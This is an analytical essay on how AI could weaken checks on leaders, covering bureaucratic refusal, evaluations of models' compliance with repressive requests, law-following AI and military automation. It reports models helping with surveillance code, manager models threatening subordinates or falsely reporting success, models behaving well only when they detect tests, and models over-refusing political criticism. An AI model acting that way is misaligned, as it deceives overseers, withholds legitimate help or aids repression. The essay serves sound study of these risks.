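Sfera is the clearest case of a tool that weakened political opposition. The Moscow authorities introduced it to speed up payment, but police then used it to find protesters. Residents who had protested before reported being arrested ahead of major holidays, before any protest had taken place. A 2022 Russian law exempts police and intelligence agencies from its limits on biometric data.

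Sania and colleagues found no clear division between democracies and autocracies in the enabling features, though they had expected a sharp one. Merged databases, gaps in regulation and users who ignored the rules appeared under both kinds of government. They also found that misuse doesn't require central control. Flock's cameras belong to various businesses, residents' associations and police departments, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for misuse.

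The finding is limited because all six systems had to qualify as tools of surveillance, predictive policing or information control, so the study was always likely to find features that could serve repression. It also left features that restrain abuse for later research, so it cannot show whether a merged database does as much harm in Manchester as in Xinjiang, where officials used one to put people in detention camps. Officials formally dismantled only Amsterdam's system, after audits found bias and tests showed that it performed worse than the method it was meant to replace. The checks worked there, but Sania and colleagues report that the British and American systems are still expanding.

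Forethought and Rozenshtein disagree about timing. Forethought's risk factors all depend on AI far beyond that of 2025, while Rozenshtein says his mechanisms need only current tools or those of the next few years. Evidence from Xinjiang supports Rozenshtein's view on surveillance. The cameras there use advanced image recognition, but investigators found that detentions were based on simple rules rather than machine learning. Davidson, however, expected AI's strategic advice to improve later than its coding or mathematics, because developers have no quick way to score a political plan and train a model on the result.

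### When the leader's opponents have AI too

Most of these tools would also work for the leader's opponents. A small newspaper could have AI read 10,000 pages of government contracts, and a judge's clerk could use it to check a long brief overnight. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts and legislatures may need to improve their AI faster than the executive does to keep the present balance. They expect the executive to have an advantage because a president can direct a single organization, while Congress is made up of hundreds of people who disagree.

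A simple model shows how much the balance matters. Suppose a leader must win *n* separate struggles to escape all the checks on him, and that his chance in each is *a*/(*a* + 1), where *a* is the ratio of his effective resources to his opponents'. His chance of winning them all is

(*a*/(*a* + 1))^*n*.

With five struggles and equal resources, the leader succeeds about 3 percent of the time. If AI gives him three times his opponents' resources, his chance rises to 24 percent, and with nine times it is 59 percent. Real leaders can try again after a defeat, and a captured court makes the next struggle easier, so the true chances would be higher. But judging by the model, keeping the two sides roughly equal makes success much less likely, even if it never stops a leader from trying.

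Even if both sides have the same model, the government has an advantage because it also holds the tax files and camera feeds and commands the police. US federal judges rely on marshals who work for the Justice Department. A judge with excellent AI might detect within an hour that officials were evading her order and still be unable to enforce it.

Sceptics can also point out that takeovers by elected leaders have often depended on popularity more than on technical capacity. Hungary's Fidesz party and its small ally won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, which let them adopt a new constitution without any opposition votes. In Ecuador, voters overwhelmingly backed Rafael Correa's constitutional assembly. Neither Fidesz nor Correa needed AI to find legal loopholes. This objection is strong for the early stages of a takeover, when the leader has to win elections and fill courts through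 lawful votes. In those stages, AI can help him only by making him more popular.

The reply is weaker about the later stages. Davidson notes that leaders who are centralizing power still rely on many other people, so they need an ideology or justification those people can accept. A leader who has lost the public's support can survive only while enough officials keep obeying him. Obedient AI would reduce the number of officials he needs, and might let him do things his own supporters would once have refused to do.

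Widespread access to AI would not protect the checks on a leader who had exclusive access to better systems. Forethought observes that developers already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and during rapid progress a few months could mean a very large gap in capability. A leader might also hide how good his systems were, so that his opponents did not realise they were outmatched. Even if everyone could use the same model, a government that could afford to run a million copies would get more help from it than a newspaper that could afford ten.

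Wider access to AI does less to counter singular loyalty, because giving the opposition better AI doesn't change whom the government's own systems obey. An opposition party might use its AI to find out exactly how the president was breaking the law, but it would still need people inside the government who were willing to stop him.

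## What is lost when AI replaces officials who can refuse

Officials can stop a leader without overpowering him, because an order has no effect until somebody carries it out. *Bureaucratic refusal* is their ability to decline, delay, question or expose an order. It matters most when courts and legislators have failed or have not yet noticed the problem.

*Civil Servant Disobedience*, by the law professor Jennifer Nou, describes resistance by officials as an ordinary part of American administrative history. She was struck that civil servants under the first Trump administration defied directives openly and in their official capacity, despite strong norms against it. She had earlier catalogued the tactics officials use against their superiors, and Legal History Blog's *A History of Bureaucratic Resistance* (2016) notes that her catalogue covers resistance in both good and bad faith.

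The tactics limit a leader in different ways. Open refusal forces him to find someone else to carry out the order. An official can delay more quietly by asking for a legal opinion, which may hold up the order until a judge has ruled on it. Asking for the order in writing makes the leader create evidence that a prosecutor could later use. Through a leak, legislators and reporters learn what is happening while they can still do something. Resignation deprives him of a skilled employee and may alarm the public, but it also lets him appoint someone more obedient.

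In October 1973, Richard Nixon ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson resigned instead. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left. Robert Bork, the next in line, dismissed Cox that evening. The refusals didn't stop the order, but they caused such an outcry that Nixon soon had to surrender White House tapes and accept a new special prosecutor. He left office within ten months.

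American officials also have some legal right to resist unlawful orders. *Civil Servant Suits*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, describes this right as rarely exercised and little understood, and considers what would happen if courts let officials sue over orders they believe are illegal. Judges could then review every executive order that requires civil servants to take part. Automation would weaken this check before it had fully developed, because there may be no employee to sue when an AI system carries out the order.

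### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose an order needs the work of 100 officials, and each independently refuses with probability 5 percent. The chance that all of them comply is

0.95^100 ≈ 0.6 percent.

Now suppose that 100 copies of one AI model do the work. Because they have the same training, as a first approximation they all accept the order or all refuse it. If the probability that they refuse is 5 percent, the order succeeds 95 percent of the time.

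The average number of refusals is five in both cases. With people, there are almost always a few refusals, while with the copies there are usually none and occasionally 100.

This comparison overstates the protection officials provide, because few orders need every official to comply. If 90 of the 100 are enough, the order can succeed despite ten refusals, and the chance of ten or fewer is 98.9 percent. The leader would then be slightly more likely to succeed with the officials than with the machines.

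Officials don't decide independently either. They talk to one another, and they react to the same features of an order. Suppose four in five orders look routine and the rest look alarming, and each official has a 1 percent chance of refusing a routine-looking order and a 21 percent chance of refusing an alarming one. The average refusal rate is still 5 percent, but the chance that all 100 comply is now about 0.8 × 0.99^100, or 29 percent.

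| Who does the work | Order succeeds if all 100 must comply | Order succeeds if 90 are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 100 officials who decide independently | 0.6% | 99% |
| 100 officials who react to alarming orders | 29% | 80% |
| 100 copies of one model | 95% | 95% |

The 80 percent figure is the most instructive one here. Those officials let nearly every routine order through and block nearly every alarming one, which is roughly what a citizen would want. A model that refuses only 5 percent of orders could block at most a quarter of the alarming ones. A model that refused every alarming order would be at least as good a check as the officials. A model's value as a check therefore depends on the disposition its designers gave it.

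A leader can also benefit from AI while officials still make every decision. Suppose an order needs every official involved to comply, and each independently has a 95 percent chance of doing so. If drafting tools let ten officials do the work of 100, the chance that all of them comply rises from 0.6 percent (0.95^100) to 60 percent (0.95^10).

A leader can also try again after a refusal, as Nixon did. If three officials each have an independent two-thirds chance of refusing, all three refuse only about 30 percent of the time. Retrying takes far less effort with an AI model. Copies of a model can respond differently to different wording, so a user might rephrase a request ten times in a few minutes. If each version had an independent 80 percent chance of being refused, at least one would get through about 89 percent of the time. A human official who received ten versions of an improper order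 would notice and might tell someone.

### How readily machines comply

The examples above assume that people and machines refuse equally often. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested this assumption. Participants called principals handed a task to an agent and could earn more if the agent cheated. In one task, the agent reported die rolls, and the principal earned more for higher reported numbers.

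Some principals had to tell a machine exactly what to do, while others could get it to cheat without telling it to, by setting a broad goal or choosing examples for it to learn from. An earlier version of the paper, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports that principals sought more cheating when they could use these vaguer methods, whether or not they had chosen to delegate.

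Köbis and colleagues also had principals write instructions in ordinary language, some for human agents and some for large language models. Principals did not always ask the models to cheat more than they asked the humans to, but the models were far more likely to carry out fully unethical instructions. Adding a rule that specifically prohibited cheating on the task reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

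Cheating over die rolls is very different from detaining an opposition leader, and a small experiment cannot reproduce the fear of losing a career or pension that may lead a person to obey a grave order. The two findings still apply fairly well to government. A minister who asks an AI system for "fewer fraudulent claims" can avoid learning how it achieves them. A prohibition on a specific task protects the public only if somebody foresees the abuse and writes the prohibition, and that job may fall to the staff of the leader who wants the abuse.

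*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) has since tested 24 newer models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, on 576 requests that concern power itself. The models refused 3.1 percent of requests in which the user would gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5 percent of those in which somebody else would lose power and the user would gain none, and 23.6 percent of those in which the user would take power from somebody else. Among requests of this last type, refusals rose from 13.8 percent when the loser was an individual to 41.3 percent when it was a whole society.

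Most of the requests behind these seemingly low rates were much milder than a self-coup. None involved illegal or harmful means, and a user who wants a rival's job may deserve help. The differences between models are more informative. Average refusal rates, including those for control requests unrelated to power, ranged from 1.3 to 35.2 percent. Models that often refused one type of request also tended to refuse the others. A government that chooses a supplier is therefore also choosing, perhaps unknowingly, how often its automated staff will refuse requests.

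In *The Dictatorship Eval*, the political scientist Andrew Hall used more sinister requests, based on what authoritarian governments have done. In March 2026 he gave five leading models 138 scenarios, including requests to build mass surveillance systems and to find a company's critics through its user data. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 percent.

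All five models did badly when Hall hid the purpose inside a programming job. He asked for small changes to software whose code plainly showed that it served repression, and they almost always complied. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning the database's purpose. Claude once added a feature while warning of "a significant concern", and in a rare case refused to improve code for targeting dissidents.

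Human officials have the same weakness when a leader divides an abuse into small clerical tasks. A clerk who copies one list of addresses may not know why anyone wants it. But she may hear something at lunch, or see the police vans a week later, and stop copying. An AI system that sees only its own file can't find out in these ways. Hall used other language models to score the answers and had not yet checked the scores against human judgement, so the exact percentages are provisional, but the gap between direct requests and programming jobs is too large for scoring errors to explain easily.

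Developers have begun to act on such results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes a measure inspired by Hall's test, which covers planning for coups and self-coups, election tampering and politically motivated surveillance. The company found the model much less open to misuse in general than comparable predecessors, though it still occasionally complied with extreme requests. Two months later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that this model cooperated with misuse less than any other the company had tested. These are mostly the company's own tests. Hall writes in his newsletter, Free Systems, that Anthropic uses his scenarios for training as well as evaluation, so better scores may partly reflect training on those scenarios. He wants to keep new ones secret.

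In a heavily automated ministry, AI systems would receive many of their orders from other AI systems. Martorell and colleagues found that models refused power-shifting requests more often when the user claimed to be an AI agent, which is mildly reassuring. CaML's *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* (2026) examined what a manager model does after a subordinate model refuses a task. The results differed sharply by developer, and only Anthropic's models as a group avoided both threats and false reports of success. If a manager model can threaten a subordinate that refuses or hide its refusal, the people at the top may never learn of the refusal.

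An AI's refusals can also serve the authorities. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that models routinely refuse to help users get around rules, even when the rules are deeply unjust or come from an illegitimate authority. In a follow-up described in Philosophy of Computing's *Blind Refusal* (2026), users asked for help evading authoritarian measures like those in Hall's scenarios, and the models again deferred too readily to authority.

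Political criticism shows a similar pattern. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) found that models refused 34 percent of requests for material criticizing restrictive governments, compared with 14 percent when the governments were permissive. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese-developed models were more likely to refuse the same political request when it concerned China. A human official who would refuse to help plan a coup may also show a family how to delay an eviction. A model that refuses both requests would replace only part of what the official did.

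### What governments have automated

Most government AI tools are far from replacing an official's judgement. A *drafting aid* summarizes documents or writes a letter for an official to read and sign, and she can still refuse. A system that *decides* or *acts*, for example by stopping a benefit or sending a demand for money, can remove her from the case. Britain's "Humphrey" tools, which sort responses to public consultations and take minutes, are drafting aids.

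*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) cites a US official who told the *Washington Post* in February 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency's end goal was "replacing the human workforce with machines." A month later, the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, proposed that AI take over some of civil servants' work.

More than 300,000 employees left the US federal government in 2025, by its personnel office's count, and it hired far fewer. Most of them accepted offers to resign or retire, so their departure is poor evidence that AI was already doing their jobs. The federal inventory of AI uses doesn't show whether it was, because it counts a transcription tool and a system that selects people for investigation as one use each. So far there is stronger evidence that the number of officials has fallen than that machines could carry out a contested order alone.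 But even without such machines, having fewer officials can weaken refusal, as the example of the ten officials showed.

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows what can happen when an automated system makes decisions. From 2015 the government estimated welfare recipients' earnings by spreading the annual income in their tax records evenly across the year. It then demanded repayment from people who appeared to have been overpaid. Many had worked irregularly and owed nothing. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method lacked a legal basis, but senior officials went ahead. The government eventually accepted that it had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people.

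The Robodebt scheme shows that officials who can refuse often don't, although it was not a power grab and used a crude formula rather than AI. Staff inside the agencies objected, but their managers overrode or ignored them. Automation made that easier because the scheme no longer needed an employee to examine each debt and agree that it was real.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If human refusal declines, engineers might build refusal into the AI systems that replace officials. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues call a system that obeys its boss regardless of the law an "AI henchman". They propose *law-following AI*, which serves its boss loyally but refuses to act illegally on the boss's behalf. The law would place duties directly on AI agents, drawn from a broad set of laws that includes core parts of constitutional and criminal law. It would also require developers to design agents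 that obey these duties, at least in high-stakes work such as government.

Lawyers usually prefer to punish the people who misuse a tool. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues accept that this helps but point out that legal immunities often protect governments and their officials from lawsuits. A citizen might win nothing after an unlawful raid, which makes preventing the raid more valuable.

Older proposals for law-abiding machines required programmers to translate each legal rule into code, which does not work for a phrase such as "unreasonable search". Current models can read statutes and judgments in ordinary language, look up recent changes and, in principle, consult a human lawyer about a hard case. The proposal for law-following AI also requires AI agents to have legal duties without the full rights of a legal person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds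 precedents for this in existing law, including Spain's, but has doubts about the technical side of the proposal.

A buyer would also need to know that the system will refuse. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan 2025) argues that governments should verify this before they entrust AI agents with state power. But models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, so a system could pass every inspection by obeying the law only during inspections. Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes recognised tests, both in what the model wrote and in its internal activity, although the effects on its behaviour appeared modest.

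Anthropic has taken a related approach with *Claude's constitution* (2026), which sets out the values the company tries to train into its models. In a passage on "many hands", Anthropic reasons that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, and that AI could remove this check. It therefore wants Claude to refuse to help with such seizures, as those people might have done, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a *California Law Review* article, quotes the constitution's comparison of Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters.

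The two proposals would lead to different results in some of the most important cases. Suppose a president's party lawfully passes a statute that retires half the judges, and he tells an AI system to prepare the dismissal letters. A system that follows the law would write them. Under Anthropic's approach, Claude would also have to consider whether the president was acquiring power by a fair process and would remain accountable, and it might refuse. A rule based on legality would therefore miss much executive aggrandizement, but applying a test of legitimacy requires a machine to make a political judgement about an elected government.

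Both proposals also depend on the people who can change the model, and a model is much easier to change quickly than a civil service of 100,000 people. Anthropic keeps "helpful-only" versions of its models, without the usual safeguards, for testing. Hall thinks the chief executive of a leading AI company, or a powerful government official, will always be able to get around a model's limits. Built-in refusal is therefore likely to restrain a police chief or a junior minister much better than a president who can order a new version.

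### Who should set the limits

Anthropic's approach lets a private company decide what an elected government may do with its own tools. An essay in Lawfare questions the company's authority to issue a "constitution", a word that normally means limits on rulers that protect the ruled. Hall similarly argues that companies should not be able to overrule a democratically elected government, and the Pentagon made much the same complaint in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic. The objection is much weaker against law-following AI, because legislators would write the laws the machine obeys and could also require it to obey them.

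Even then, a government's lawyers may sincerely defend an order that a court strikes down a year later, and an AI system that has to act today cannot wait for the ruling. Mistakes would also be common. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 1 government order in 1,000 is unlawful, and that an AI system refuses 95 percent of unlawful orders but mistakenly refuses 2 percent of lawful ones. Out of 100,000 orders, it would correctly refuse 95 and wrongly refuse 1,998, so more than 95 percent of its refusals would be errors. Managers would soon demand a way to override refusals and get used to using it.

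A better design might have the system pause a doubtful order and send it to someone outside the president's chain of command, such as an inspector or a judge. This would bring back a human who can refuse, and keep a record of the order. Reviewing about 2,100 cases in 100,000 would be manageable. But the review would protect little if the president could appoint and dismiss the reviewer.

Some people would welcome the decline of bureaucratic refusal, because officials also obstruct lawful policies that voters have chosen. Michael Herz, reviewing Nou's article for Jotwell, calls it a truism that political appointees lack perfect control over career staff. A new government's programme may quietly stall as a result. The Civitas Institute criticizes the "resistance" view of the civil service, citing the example of a Senate witness who had written that service members should refuse unethical orders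 "whether illegal or not". If every official refused orders they considered unethical, elections would change rather little. An AI workforce that promptly carried out lawful orders and refused unlawful ones could serve democracy better than a human workforce that does neither reliably.

That is a good argument for law-following AI, but a poor one for replacing officials before anyone knows how to build and verify it. When officials obstruct a lawful policy, ministers can discipline them, and legislators can change the rules. But if an obedient AI system helps a leader escape control by the courts and voters, there may be nobody left with the power to correct the mistake.

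## How the security services could become the route to a seizure of power

A leader with illegitimate plans depends most on soldiers, police officers and intelligence officers, who can arrest his opponents or refuse to. He may use these services against his rivals, or they may escape civilian control. Measures that reduce one of these risks can increase the other. For example, protecting an intelligence chief from dismissal makes it harder for a president to use him against the opposition, but a chief whom nobody can dismiss may start choosing targets himself.

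### Abuses in democracies

The FBI under J. Edgar Hoover had both problems. From 1956 to 1971 it ran secret programmes called COINTELPRO, at first against American Communists and later against civil rights groups, the Ku Klux Klan and opponents of the Vietnam War. Agents spread false rumours and tried to break up marriages and get people sacked. In 1964 they sent recordings from hidden microphones to Martin Luther King, with an anonymous letter that he read as a suggestion to kill himself.

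The Senate's Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976, found that the attorneys general responsible for supervising the FBI had known only part of what the bureau was doing. It also found that presidents of both parties had used the bureau for political ends. Lyndon Johnson, for example, had it run checks on the staff of Barry Goldwater, his opponent in 1964. FBI headquarters held more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files, far more than its analysts could read closely, but AI could read all of them.

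Congress responded with permanent intelligence committees, a special court for foreign intelligence wiretaps and a ten-year limit on the FBI director's term. But the public had learned of COINTELPRO only because burglars broke into a small FBI office in Pennsylvania in 1971 and mailed its files to newspapers.

A more recent case comes from Poland. In 2019, somebody repeatedly hacked Krzysztof Brejza's phone while he was running the opposition's parliamentary campaign. They used Pegasus, spyware that its Israeli maker says it sells only to governments. State television broadcast doctored versions of his messages. After a change of government, the justice minister told parliament that the security services had used Pegasus on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Many of them may have been ordinary criminal suspects, and judges had approved much of the surveillance, often without knowing how powerful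 the tool was.

When Kyriakos Mitsotakis became prime minister of Greece in 2019, he put the national intelligence service under his own office. Two years later the service tapped the phone of Nikos Androulakis, who was running to lead an opposition party, and someone tried to infect the phone with Predator spyware. Mitsotakis said the wiretap was legal but wrong, and that he had not known about it. His government denied using Predator. If Mitsotakis was telling the truth, a service can spy on a prime minister's rivals without his knowledge even when it answers directly to him.

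Neither affair ended in a takeover. Poland's governing party lost the 2023 election despite the spyware, and the public learned how widely the services had used it mainly because the party lost.

### Why a coup needs soldiers

Spying can weaken an opposition, but a leader who has lost a vote or a court case needs people who will hold buildings and make arrests to stay in power. In April 1961, four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop France from leaving Algeria. President Charles de Gaulle went on the radio and forbade soldiers to obey them. Many conscripts heard him on their transistor radios and refused to cooperate, and the revolt collapsed within days. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers in a coup mostly try to end up on the same side as each other, so plotters work hard to look certain to win.

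Soldiers and police can help stop a coup by obeying orders half-heartedly. When South Korea's Constitutional Court removed President Yoon in 2025, it said legislators had managed to vote down martial law partly because soldiers and police carried out their orders passively.

Forethought points out that a few battalions have sufficed for past coups when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Most of the army therefore doesn't have to join. It only has to stay in barracks, and this changes what a plotter would want from military AI. Suppose that 20 battalions are close enough to the capital to stop a coup, and that each independently has a 10 percent chance of doing so. The chance that none intervenes is

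0.9^20 ≈ 12 percent.

If machines have replaced the soldiers in 15 of those battalions and the plotter can keep the machines idle, only five battalions can still choose to intervene. The chance that none does rises to 0.9^5, or 59 percent, even though no machine has fought for him. Real battalions watch one another, as Singh stresses, so they are more likely to move together than these figures assume. But a smaller group would still be less likely to contain an officer who moves first.

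### Routes through automated forces

Forethought describes several ways military AI could aid a coup, including through a flawed command structure. In its example, a country hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief, and the engineers train them to follow both him and the law without settling which takes priority. The robots will carry out some illegal orders as a result, even though nobody had planned a coup when the army bought them.

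In June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security that orders a revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, report that the memo makes commanders accountable for AI through the military chain of command. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, supports that principle but warns that it works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks. This accountability offers little protection against a president, who sits at the top of the chain.

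The memorandum also demands that no company be able to disable or materially alter a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval. This demand followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Such a requirement makes it harder for a company's chief executive to hijack an army, but it also means that a company could not lawfully switch off robots that a president was using against the legislature.

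The Pentagon is planning a new command for autonomous forces. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials set deadlines for firming up the plan two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command. If it came to control most of the country's autonomous weapons, that concentration would make them easier to inspect but also easier for a plotter to seize.

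Another route is hacking. A few people in a government or an AI company might have much better cyber tools than the military's own defenders, and could take over machines the army had already deployed. They would not need rank or anyone's loyalty. Forethought recommends buying military AI from several independent suppliers, but its own point about battalions complicates this advice. If a plotter has a 20 percent chance of breaking into any one supplier's systems, each additional supplier raises the chance of breaking into at least one.

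| Suppliers | What the plotter needs | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| One | That supplier's systems | 20% |
| Three | All three suppliers' systems | 0.8% |
| Three | Any one supplier's systems | 49% |

Buying machines from several suppliers protects the state only if somebody has the authority to send the other forces against hijacked machines without waiting for the leader's approval. Suppose there are three suppliers. If the other suppliers' machines would fight the hijacked ones, a plotter has to hijack all three suppliers' machines, and diversity is an excellent defence. But if the others would stand idle waiting for orders, hijacking one supplier's machines is enough, and the plotter has three suppliers to try.

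A **secret build-up** of weapons would bypass the existing army. Building weapons has always taken large numbers of engineers and factory workers, any of whom might reveal the project. Forethought thinks AI could do the research and robots the manufacturing, with almost no human witnesses. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and might eventually cost less than $1. This route needs the most advanced AI, and outsiders can still notice the land, metal and electricity a factory uses. An agency with a classified budget could explain these away more easily than a company could.

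All these routes involve a plotter, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the state without one. In this account, states serve human interests partly because citizens vote and partly because states need human work. Even regimes that did terrible things depended on people, and tended to collapse if they failed to meet people's basic needs. The same reasoning applies to the security services. An army that recruits from the public has to keep recruits and their families reasonably content, and will struggle to make them fire on their own neighbourhoods. Competition with foreign rivals could push each army to replace its soldiers with AI a few units at a time, for sound military reasons, until it no longer depended on the public.

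Preventing a coup would not stop this process. For instance, a rule that no one person may command too many robots would leave the army just as independent of citizens. A legislature could respond by requiring a minimum number of human soldiers, as long as it still controlled the budget. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that explicit controls such as voting would stay strong once human work was no longer needed, and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the wider process.

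### Intelligence agencies as AI supervisors

Governments have a sound reason to involve intelligence agencies in AI safety. Someone must judge whether a new model could help hackers shut down a power grid, and few civilian regulators have staff with both the skill and the security clearances to do this.

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), requires the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Pentagon, acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) explains that developers of such models may choose to give the government access 30 days before release. However, they cannot refuse the label or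 contest the test, and officials may withhold their results from them.

Publishing the test could show hostile states which attacks the government can detect, but secrecy also keeps evidence from the people who are supposed to supervise the agencies. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to Congress's own auditors. Journalists also cannot get the criteria or results through freedom of information requests. She contrasts this with drug approvals, where regulators publish their criteria and courts can review the records. She also cites news reports that, days after the order, the administration asked the government's civilian AI testing centre to stop publishing its assessments.

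American surveillance shows how classification can defeat oversight. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to an NSA programme because the plaintiffs could not prove that the agency had intercepted their communications, as its targets were secret. The next month Senator Ron Wyden asked the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said that it did not do so wittingly. Wyden sat on the intelligence committee and knew otherwise, but secrecy rules prevented him from telling the public. Edward Snowden's leaks that summer revealed that the NSA was collecting the phone records of most Americans.

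The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it uses software flaws to spy as well as helping to fix them. For years it kept one Windows flaw secret, and it warned Microsoft only after learning that outsiders had obtained its tool for exploiting it. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017. Hackers published the tool a month later, and others used it that May in the WannaCry attack on computers without the fix. If the agency's tests show that a model can find hundreds of such flaws, it may want to keep a few secret for spying.

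### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy on AI, which his administration now calls super intelligence. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the force. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

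The Hindustan Times lists three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth are members. Former White House AI adviser David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government.

The Force has 120 days to report on AI risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of overregulation. It adopted its charter on 15 October, so the report is due around 12 February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. Michael will build a system for AI companies to warn the government of hacks, breaches and other incidents.

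Clayton and the National Cyber Director will lead a working group on the White House Accord, which AI executives signed in late September. The signatories committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". MeriTalk (2026) reports that the Force is considering mandatory incident reporting, after incidents such as Anthropic's AI agents submitting 20 incomplete visa applications during tests. Clayton said the public wants to know that "the government is the cop on the beat".

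There is no public evidence that anyone designed the Force to help a power grab. It can recommend policies but cannot deploy troops or open a wiretap. Its design would deserve the same scrutiny under a president whom everyone trusted. The Force's leaders are all presidential appointees, and its report goes to the president and his chief of staff. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticized the Force for lacking authorization from Congress. UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US* relays a Politico report that several influential Republican senators had no warning of the plan.

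An incident-reporting system could be very useful, but if the Pentagon ran it, the executive branch would learn about companies' failures without disclosing its own to anyone else. Congress could partly correct this by requiring companies to send the same reports to its committees at the same time, with a public summary.

The Justice Department created its own task force on 5 November. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* reports that it includes the FBI and will be the department's main contact with Clayton's group. The task force's founding memorandum describes misuse by foreign states, international criminal organizations, and individuals or companies that break the law, which closely matches the misuse picture. At the task force's request, prosecutors should notify it before they bring charges in AI cases. This will help prevent conflicting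 prosecutions, but it will also give political appointees early notice of any case that involves an ally.

Congress may increase its oversight. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the Democratic majorities elected in November will investigate AI companies' dealings with the administration.

### Which restraints survive automation

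The armed forces of most established democracies could overthrow the government but never try. Military law, rivalry between services and professional norms all help explain why, but automation would affect each one differently.

If machines replaced soldiers, **military law** would mainly restrain the officers who command them. An American soldier must obey lawful orders, and a court can convict him for following one that is plainly illegal. A court can't punish a robot, but it can punish the officer in command. If one officer commands machines that do the work of 800 soldiers, the law can deter far fewer people from following illegal orders and protect far fewer who refuse them. The threat of punishment also deters plotters only if they think they may fail.

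Rival armed services could still protect against coups if machines replace soldiers, because this safeguard doesn't depend on anyone's conscience. The political scientist Erica De Bruin has found that armed bodies outside the regular military make coup attempts more likely to fail, although they don't seem to make attempts rarer, and creating a new one can provoke a coup. But if an army and a national guard take software updates from the same company, whoever controls the updates controls both.

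Professional norms would suffer most, because machines would replace the people who hold them. Developers can train a system to refuse illegal orders, but a later order can change the system. An agency's internal rules are similarly fragile. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the chief AI officer of the Department of Homeland Security may now waive any requirement of its AI directive, including its bans on certain uses. The officer must document the reasons and stay within the law and government-wide policy. The directive bars the department from arresting or searching people on the basis of AI output alone, but the officer could waive that protection unless law or government-wide policy also requires it.

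Legislators could protect some of people's ability to refuse orders, for example by requiring human soldiers and police for any armed operation inside the country. The military case for automation is mostly about fighting foreign enemies, so such a rule might weaken national defence only slightly. It would work only if the country kept enough human units at home to enforce it against automated forces, and an army that had automated to save money might not have them.

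## Emergency powers over AI

An emergency power lets an executive skip steps that the law normally requires during a crisis. How easily a leader can abuse it depends on who can declare an emergency, what the declaration allows, who reviews it and how it ends. In the United States, most of these rules come from the National Emergencies Act of 1976.

Under that act, the president can declare a national emergency by proclamation alone. In late 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to pause advanced AI, "declared" AI an emergency, but *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) explains that only the president has that power. The act does not define an emergency, but it requires the president to name the statutes he will use. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, has counted more than 120 that a declaration makes available. The emergency lapses after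 a year unless the president renews it, which he can do indefinitely. Jimmy Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran was still in force more than 45 years later.

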